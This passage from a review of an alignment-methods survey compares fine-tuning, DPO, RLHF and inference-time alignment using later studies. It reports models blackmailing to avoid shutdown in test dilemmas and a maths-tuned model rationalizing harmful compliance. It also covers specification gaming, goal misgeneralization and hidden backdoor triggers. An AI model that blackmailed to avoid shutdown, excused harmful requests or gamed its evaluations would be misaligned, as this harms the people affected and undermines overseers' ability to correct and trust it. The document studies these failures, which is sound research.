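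But SFT sometimes does generalize. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 maths problems with long, verified reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at maths but had gained little elsewhere, as earlier studies had found. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions and from 37.5% to 55.1% on coding. Scores on many tests fell before they recovered, so a short experiment can end when the model's scores are at their lowest.

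This success depended on model size and data quality. A model with 1.7 billion parameters gained little or nothing from the same training. The larger model's coding score dropped to 20.4% when it was trained on human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems, compared with 40.3% for clean solutions that also lacked the long reasoning. This strongly supports the survey's claim that SFT depends heavily on data quality.

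Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO on the same model and problems, and SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. They don't claim a general advantage for SFT, because the two methods used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to reward design.

Their safety results matter more for alignment. The model's reasoning ability carried over to new areas, but after training only on maths, it also became more likely to comply with harmful requests. It justified doing so, with phrases such as "for educational purposes", in 67.3% of its responses, up from 6.3% before training. The figure was 31.0% after training on the same problems without the long reasoning. Ren and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to work around obstacles and that this habit extended to its own refusals.

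*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied how alignment itself generalizes. Earlier tests had shown that models from several companies sometimes used blackmail in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. According to a summary, Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical deliberation to the same responses reduced it to 3%. About 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the test. Imitation can therefore generalize well when the examples include the reasons for the behaviour. The survey's verdict holds for DPO on a fixed dataset and for brief or careless fine-tuning, but not for SFT in general.

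### The alignment tax at inference time

The survey doesn't grade SFT on the alignment tax, but Ivison and colleagues measured one for DPO. Training their model with DPO on the Nectar dataset raised its truthfulness score from 56.6 to 68.1 but lowered its coding score from 45.1 to 39.0. PPO on the same data left coding almost unchanged at 45.6, but raised truthfulness only to 60.1.

Wang and colleagues reason that inference-time methods have no alignment tax because they leave the model's parameters unchanged. But unchanged parameters guarantee only that the model's original abilities return when the method is switched off. Users receive output produced with the method on, so any tax would have to be measured under that condition.

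The case for prompting alone rested largely on URIAL, which adds an instruction and a few examples to each prompt. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), which introduced it, reported a score of 4.63 on a five-point scale for the untuned Mistral-7B with URIAL, against 4.44 for the official fine-tuned version. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) later compared more models with their official fine-tuned versions on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. URIAL scored lower than fine-tuning for every model except Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, both of which had been in the original study. It did significantly worse on the second turn, possibly because its examples contain no follow-up questions.

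Prompting also adds computation, because the model must process the examples with every request. URIAL's prompt takes 1,011 tokens with three examples and 2,026 with eight. The longer version would fill about half of Llama-2-13B's 4,096-token context window. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists limited context and poor generalization from a few examples as weaknesses of most prompting methods.

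Methods that intervene during generation can directly reduce a model's abilities. In one approach, an aligned "guidance" model supplies the next token whenever the original model is unsure. *To Intervene or Not* (2026) measured the effect for several pairs of models and tasks. Compared with the original model without guidance, scores rose for some combinations and fell for others, including a gain of 0.19 and a loss of 0.33. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) explains that this approach can harm specialized models because a general-purpose guidance model intervenes at every uncertain point, even where the specialized model's own training should decide the wording.

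Other results are more encouraging. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) reports that untuned Qwen3 models, steered on only 20% to 40% of tokens, matched or beat their fine-tuned versions on most benchmarks. Nearly all the models tested were best aligned when between 20% and 80% of tokens were steered. Steering more than a model's best share brought no further improvement and could make alignment worse. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested three methods that adjust the internal activity of a 70-billion-parameter model, and none measurably slowed the model when it handled one request at a time. Inference-time methods can therefore avoid the tax, but whether they do depends on the method, the models and the task.

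### The cost and stability of RLHF

The survey calls RLHF "notorious" for unstable training and points out that it requires at least three large models in memory: the model being trained, the reference model and the reward model. PPO normally adds a fourth, which estimates the expected reward.

Xu and colleagues saw this instability too, but traced much of it to the training set-up. On introductory programming problems, their fine-tuned 34-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 38.6%. PPO with small batches of 64 examples reduced this to 18.0%. Putting the learning signals on a common scale brought it back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and gradually updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%.

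Two later changes made reinforcement learning simpler. GRPO removes the need for the fourth model by generating several answers to the same prompt and comparing each one's reward with the group's average. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, and two of four answers are correct, the average is 0.5. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. When all four are correct or all four are wrong, the model learns nothing from the prompt.

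The other change was to replace the reward model with an automatic check wherever an answer is clearly right or wrong. Lanchantin and colleagues used a program to check the model's maths answers against known solutions, so this part of the training needed no human preference labels. They still used a reward model for open-ended requests, which have no such check. Training on both kinds of task together gave better results on open-ended requests than training on open-ended requests alone.

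Reinforcement learning remained expensive. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 high-end graphics processors to train an 8-billion-parameter model and at least eight more to generate responses. Their results suggest a way to save money, since DPO that updated its generating model only every 100 training steps solved 58.9% of the maths problems, about the same as the fully online version. *OffSeeker* (2026) avoids online training altogether because of its cost, and instead trains research agents with DPO on about 21,000 fixed preference pairs.

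The survey was right that the method is expensive but overestimated how much the expense would limit its adoption. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes online reinforcement learning as predominant in aligning the most advanced language models, including those built for reasoning and agentic work.

### Interpretability and specification gaming

The survey considers SFT harder to interpret than RLHF because it has no separate reward model to examine. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters after training with six methods, testing how well a simple classifier could tell preferred from rejected responses using only the model's internal activity. The classifier did about as well after PPO as before. After DPO it did worse in two of the three models,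 which fits the survey's verdict.

But the clearest signals came from KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which trains directly on responses labelled desirable or undesirable and also has no separate reward model. The survey's rule puts KTO in the SFT family, so the lack of a reward model can't explain why DPO's signals were harder to read. The classifier also shows only that the information is present, and people may still not understand how the model uses it.

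Anthropic's work on the blackmail test is a recent case of specification gaming. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations like those in the test improved the model's score, which was a stand-in for good conduct, but not its results in separate audits. In this case the researchers could detect the problem because they knew what to look for and had the audits to compare.

The preference labels used in RLHF and DPO are also stand-ins for what developers want, so training can work as designed and still produce a model they don't want. When Ivison and colleagues trained a model on votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, its score for following instructions rose from 44.2 to 50.8. But its safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3, apparently because the voters tended to prefer more toxic answers.

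### Superalignment and automated oversight

For scalable oversight, Wang and colleagues look mainly to OpenAI's Superalignment project, which they describe as a commitment of 20% of the company's computing resources over four years. The project aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system that would align more powerful systems. This required a training method that generalizes and keeps humans in control, automatic ways to find problematic behaviour and its internal causes, and a final stress test. In the stress test, researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether their tools detected them.

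OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. The proceedings version, published three months later, still describes the project as current. The publication schedule may be the only reason, but the survey's main answer to the oversight problem was out of date by the time the survey was published.

Work on automated researchers continued elsewhere. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports on AI agents that proposed and tested remedies for ten alignment failures. Anthropic calls the results "early positive signals" that such automation could soon become practical, and has released the software.

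The same work shows why oversight remains unsolved. The agents need a measure of success, and Anthropic acknowledges that evaluations such as Petri, its automated testing tool, are only proxies for real-world misalignment. Anthropic also did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and it still wants to make Claude better at measuring subtle failures. Automation can produce many more remedies than human researchers could, but people have to rely on automated tests to judge them.

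### Three scenarios and the norms of a society

The survey also presents three scenarios from a statement of Anthropic's views on AI safety. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods such as RLHF and Constitutional AI are largely sufficient, and safety failures are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is possible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can reliably control a system more intelligent than humans, so people should not develop or deploy such systems.

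These are better understood as possible answers to how difficult alignment is than as categories of alignment approaches, which is what Wang and colleagues call them. They don't say which they consider most likely. The blackmail results count against the most optimistic scenario, since models from several companies misbehaved after ordinary alignment training. Better training examples greatly reduced the problem, which fits the intermediate scenario. That reduction is little evidence for or against the pessimistic scenario, which concerns systems more capable than any in these experiments.

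The survey proposes "socialization alignment". Because societies have different values, a model should follow the norms of the society where it is used and adjust to them through repeated interaction. This would address part of the generalization challenge. The survey also covers a related method, Stable Alignment, which trains a model on conversations in a simulated society of AI agents, though the simulation may not reflect the norms of any real society.

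This proposal is in tension with Wang and colleagues' complaint that current models merely learn what people prefer and have no inherent understanding of what is good. A model that adopts local norms also learns what the people around it approve of, and those norms may be unjust. The survey suggests drawing on ethics and the social sciences, but doesn't say what a model should do when ethical principles and local norms conflict, or who decides what the norms are in a divided society. In their 2025 review, Pan and colleagues still counted cultural variation among the underexplored problems of prompt-based alignment.

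## How the survey compares with others and how they received it

Four other surveys of alignment appeared between July and October 2023, shortly before *On the Essence and Prospect*. *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) covers AI systems in general. *Large Language Model Alignment* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2023) and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (Yufei Wang and colleagues, 2023) concentrate on language models. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) surveys the goals of alignment. Three of its five authors, Jing Yao, Xiaoyuan Yi and Xing Xie, also worked on the later survey.

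| Survey | Organizing principle | Distinctive subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Training a system, then checking and governing it | Governance, safety assurance, changes between training and use |
| Shen and colleagues | Setting the right objective, and getting the model to adopt it | Inner alignment, attacks on aligned models |
| Yufei Wang and colleagues | Data, training and evaluation | Collecting instructions for training |
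| Yao and colleagues | What to align a model with | Theories and tests of human values |
| Wang and colleagues | A formal definition, then families of methods | History from 1920, attempted derivations, personalized models |

### Checking a system after training

Ji and colleagues call training a system to behave well "forward alignment". "Backward alignment" means gathering evidence about whether the training worked and governing the system accordingly. It includes safety evaluations, interpretability, and rules made by governments, companies and international bodies. *On the Essence and Prospect* has only a short passage on evaluation and no section on governance.

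The difference also affects the theory. Ji and colleagues trace most failures to two causes, reward hacking and goal misgeneralization. In reward hacking, a system exploits a flawed reward, much as in the specification gaming that Wang and colleagues list among their challenges. In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. For example, when researchers moved the coin away from the end of a level in the video game CoinRun, trained agents often ignored it and ran to the end anyway. Ji and colleagues stress that goal misgeneralization can happen even when the reward is specified perfectly.

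Wang and colleagues' account of value learning does not allow for this. A perfect reward function brings their measure of misalignment, L, to zero only if the agent adopts that reward as its own goal, and the CoinRun agents did not. The survey lists generalization as a challenge, but describes it mainly in terms of goals that vary with time, culture and context, whereas the goal in CoinRun stayed the same.

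Shen and colleagues build their survey around the distinction between outer alignment, which means choosing the right objective for training, and inner alignment, which means making sure that the model actually pursues it. In 2023 they criticized earlier reviews of language model alignment for dealing mostly with outer alignment. The same criticism applies to *On the Essence and Prospect*, whose three families of methods all concern how to convey an objective to a model. However, Shen and colleagues acknowledged that much of the work on inner alignment was still theoretical or consisted of thought experiments, so a survey of existing methods had less to report there.

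Shen and colleagues also describe more approaches to scalable oversight than Wang and colleagues, who look mainly to OpenAI's Superalignment project. Several don't depend on one company, including splitting a hard task into parts that people can judge and having AI systems debate each other. A separate chapter covers attacks, such as extracting private data from a model or planting a hidden trigger for bad behaviour.

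### Two accounts of the history and the definition

Shen and colleagues also trace alignment back to Wiener, but they quote his condition about intervention. They report that essentially no alignment research took place for decades after Wiener. Discussions and papers began to appear around 2012, and by 2017 the number of papers per year had grown from fewer than 20 to over 400. These figures are another reason to doubt Wang and colleagues' claim that safety became a key technical challenge in 2008.

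Wang and colleagues base their utility formula on Christiano's definition, under which a system is aligned if it is trying to do what a person wants. Shen and colleagues reject this definition as too general, because they think almost all AI models are trying to do what their creators want. That objection seems to conflict with their own chapter on inner alignment, which is about models that may pursue something else. A stronger objection would be that the definition is imprecise, since it gives no way to tell what a model is trying to do. The utility formula is more precise, but one can apply it only if one already knows the model's utilities.

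### What the group's earlier survey adds

Yao and colleagues divide alignment goals into three levels. A model aligned with instructions completes the tasks people give it. A model aligned with preferences also does so in a way people like, for instance with clear and polite answers. A model aligned with values follows explicit principles about what is good. Yao and colleagues consider value alignment the most promising goal, because preference labels contain biases and contradictions and cover only a limited range of behaviour.

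Yao and colleagues also point out that the popular principle that a model should be helpful, honest and harmless has no settled order of priority for when the three conflict. As a basis for something better, they suggest two theories from social science, Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which distinguishes ten types of value, and moral foundations theory, which groups moral concerns under five headings such as care and fairness. Both theories describe humans, and Yao and colleagues say they still need to be adapted to AI.

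*On the Essence and Prospect* condenses all this into a paragraph on goals and a few closing remarks on ethics and social norms, though a footnote in the proceedings version refers readers to the earlier survey. Yao and colleagues don't resolve the conflict between general ethics and local norms either, but they propose testing models on dilemmas that reveal which values take priority.

Their brief chapter on algorithms helps explain one of the later survey's weaker verdicts. In 2023 they listed four classes of algorithm: in-context learning, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other methods". They put DPO in the last class, separate from plain fine-tuning, which they criticized for generalizing poorly to new inputs and for lacking negative feedback (examples of what to avoid). DPO does use negative feedback, in the form of rejected responses.

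Seven months later, Wang and colleagues moved DPO into the SFT family and judged that the whole family has limited ability to generalize, giving the new reason that these methods learn values only implicitly. But the earlier classification fits later evidence better, since DPO and plain fine-tuning sometimes performed very differently on the same task.

### Missing references

The preprint's reference list contains none of these four surveys. Its "Ji et al., 2023" is a survey by a different Ji of hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. Of the four, the proceedings version adds only Yao and colleagues, in the footnote. It also adds "Ji et al., 2024", the paper on Aligner. Jiaming Ji is the first author of both that paper and *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, which the proceedings version does not cite.

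This matters because Wang and colleagues justify their formal section by saying that the definition, essence and methods of language model alignment lack in-depth exploration, even though Shen and colleagues had already devoted a chapter to what language model alignment is, including a comparison of definitions. A utility-based definition may still have been worth adding, but readers of the survey can't tell how it improves on earlier attempts.

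### Gao and colleagues' criticism

Gao, Song and colleagues gave a more substantial response in September 2024, in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. They say that *On the Essence and Prospect* and the survey by Shen and colleagues discuss the concept of alignment extensively. They then cite both, along with a 2024 survey of preference learning, as examples of the traditional split between reinforcement learning and SFT. In their view, this split divides two groups of researchers and hides what their methods have in common. Their criticism is only a few sentences long, and they do not examine the derivations in *On the Essence and Prospect*.

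Their alternative describes preference learning with four elements: the model, the data, the feedback and the algorithm. Feedback here means anything that indicates which responses people would prefer, such as a human label, a reward model's score, a stronger model's judgement or an automatic rule. The algorithm uses this feedback to change the model.

A single formula, which they take from work on the DeepSeekMath model, describes these changes. For a prompt x and a response y made up of |y| tokens, the direction of the update is

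E[(1/|y|) Σₜ δₜ ∇ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)].

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and ∇ log π_θ is the change in the model's parameters that would most increase that token's log-probability. The gradient coefficient δₜ determines the direction and size of the step. A positive coefficient makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and zero leaves it out of the update.

Plain fine-tuning, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, DPO and PPO differ mainly in how they set one coefficient. Plain fine-tuning gives every token in its examples a coefficient of 1. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model generates several answers and trains only on the correct ones, so correct answers get 1 and wrong answers get 0. DPO gives the preferred response a positive coefficient and the rejected one a negative coefficient, and both shrink as the model learns to tell the two apart. In PPO, the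 coefficient depends on the reward.

The formula averages over the tokens of a response, whereas the standard DPO loss adds up their log-probabilities. The coefficient must therefore grow with length to reproduce standard DPO, so that a response of 100 tokens gets one five times as large as a response of 20 tokens. The formula allows this because the coefficient may depend on the whole response, but this freedom also means that the formula rules out very little. It also describes a single training step and does not directly describe the policy a method ends up with.

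### Why DPO can use fresh responses

Gao and colleagues make a stronger case when they separate the algorithm from the source of its data. The DPO loss needs only two responses to a prompt and a label for the better one, regardless of when the responses were written or which model wrote them. DPO can therefore be used online, although people often describe it as offline and reinforcement learning as online.

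In online DPO, the current model writes two responses to each prompt, and an evaluator picks the better one. The model then trains on the pair and writes the next responses with its updated parameters. The evaluator can be a person, but a reward model or another language model is faster. A dataset the model wrote before training does not achieve the same thing, because the responses become outdated as soon as the model changes.

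The experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues described earlier supports this argument, since DPO caught up with reinforcement learning once it ran online. Classifying a method only as "DPO" would leave out whether it ran online or offline, the difference that mattered most in that experiment.

Gao and colleagues sort algorithms by how many responses each update uses. Point-wise methods learn from single responses, pair-wise methods from two, and list-wise methods from a larger group. PPO and KTO are both point-wise, although Wang and colleagues' rule would put them in different families. GRPO is list-wise. So is RRHF, which trains a model to give higher-scoring responses a higher probability and which Wang and colleagues assign to SFT.

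A fourth group, "training-free" methods, resembles the survey's inference-time family. Gao and colleagues include Aligner in it, although Aligner needs training. The gradient formula doesn't apply to this group, because these methods don't update the original model.

### How far the survey's own links answer the criticism

Wang and colleagues can reply that they never treated the families as unrelated. In their abstract, they promise to show the "intrinsic connections" between methods. They also acknowledge DPO's implicit reward and report that the framework behind IPO covers both RLHF and DPO. So it is unfair to cite the survey simply as an example of a division that obscures such links.

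Their division also does not match the one between online and offline training. They place Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) in the reinforcement learning family, although they describe it as an offline method. In ReST, the latest model generates several responses to each prompt and then trains on a filtered selection of them.

But ReST also shows that the boundary is unclear, because training on selected responses looks much like fine-tuning, and Wang and colleagues classify DPO as imitation because it adjusts the policy directly on responses. RRHF is also hard to place, since it belongs to the SFT family but uses a score for each response.

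The derivations only partly support the defence. The link between RLHF and DPO is sound, but it comes from Rafailov and colleagues. The survey itself tries to merge the stages of RLHF into one objective and to present prompting as imitation learning, but neither attempt succeeds. They are more ambitious than the gradient formula of Gao and colleagues, because they try to relate the methods' aims and to include methods that involve no training. Gao and colleagues promise less, and their formula works for the methods it covers.

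Their criticism applies most clearly to the survey's verdicts. Wang and colleagues describe the links but still grade each family as a unit, as if a method's family determined how well it generalizes and performs. Separate entries for the data, the feedback and the algorithm would have made it easier to see that fresh responses can improve DPO, or that poor examples can ruin plain fine-tuning.

### Other ways to divide the field

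Later overviews divide alignment methods in several different ways. *Foundations of Large Language Models* separates instruction alignment from human preference alignment, which resembles the lower two levels in Yao and colleagues' scheme. LIMA's fine-tuning on example responses then falls under instruction alignment, while RLHF and DPO both fall under human preference alignment because they learn from preferences. This avoids the survey's least convincing grouping but leaves open where to put methods that train on values stated as principles.

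*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes how researchers try to identify the internal mechanisms behind a model's behaviour, then modify or constrain the harmful ones while preserving useful abilities. It treats interpretability as a source of new alignment methods, while Wang and colleagues treat it as an unsolved challenge for such methods. Some of the new methods, such as editing a model's internal activity while it generates text, fit the survey's third family. A permanent change to a harmful mechanism fits none of the survey's three families if it uses neither a reward nor example responses.

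*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2026, still uses the older split in its title. The split remains a reasonable way to compare training procedures, as long as the comparison also states where the responses came from and who or what judged them.
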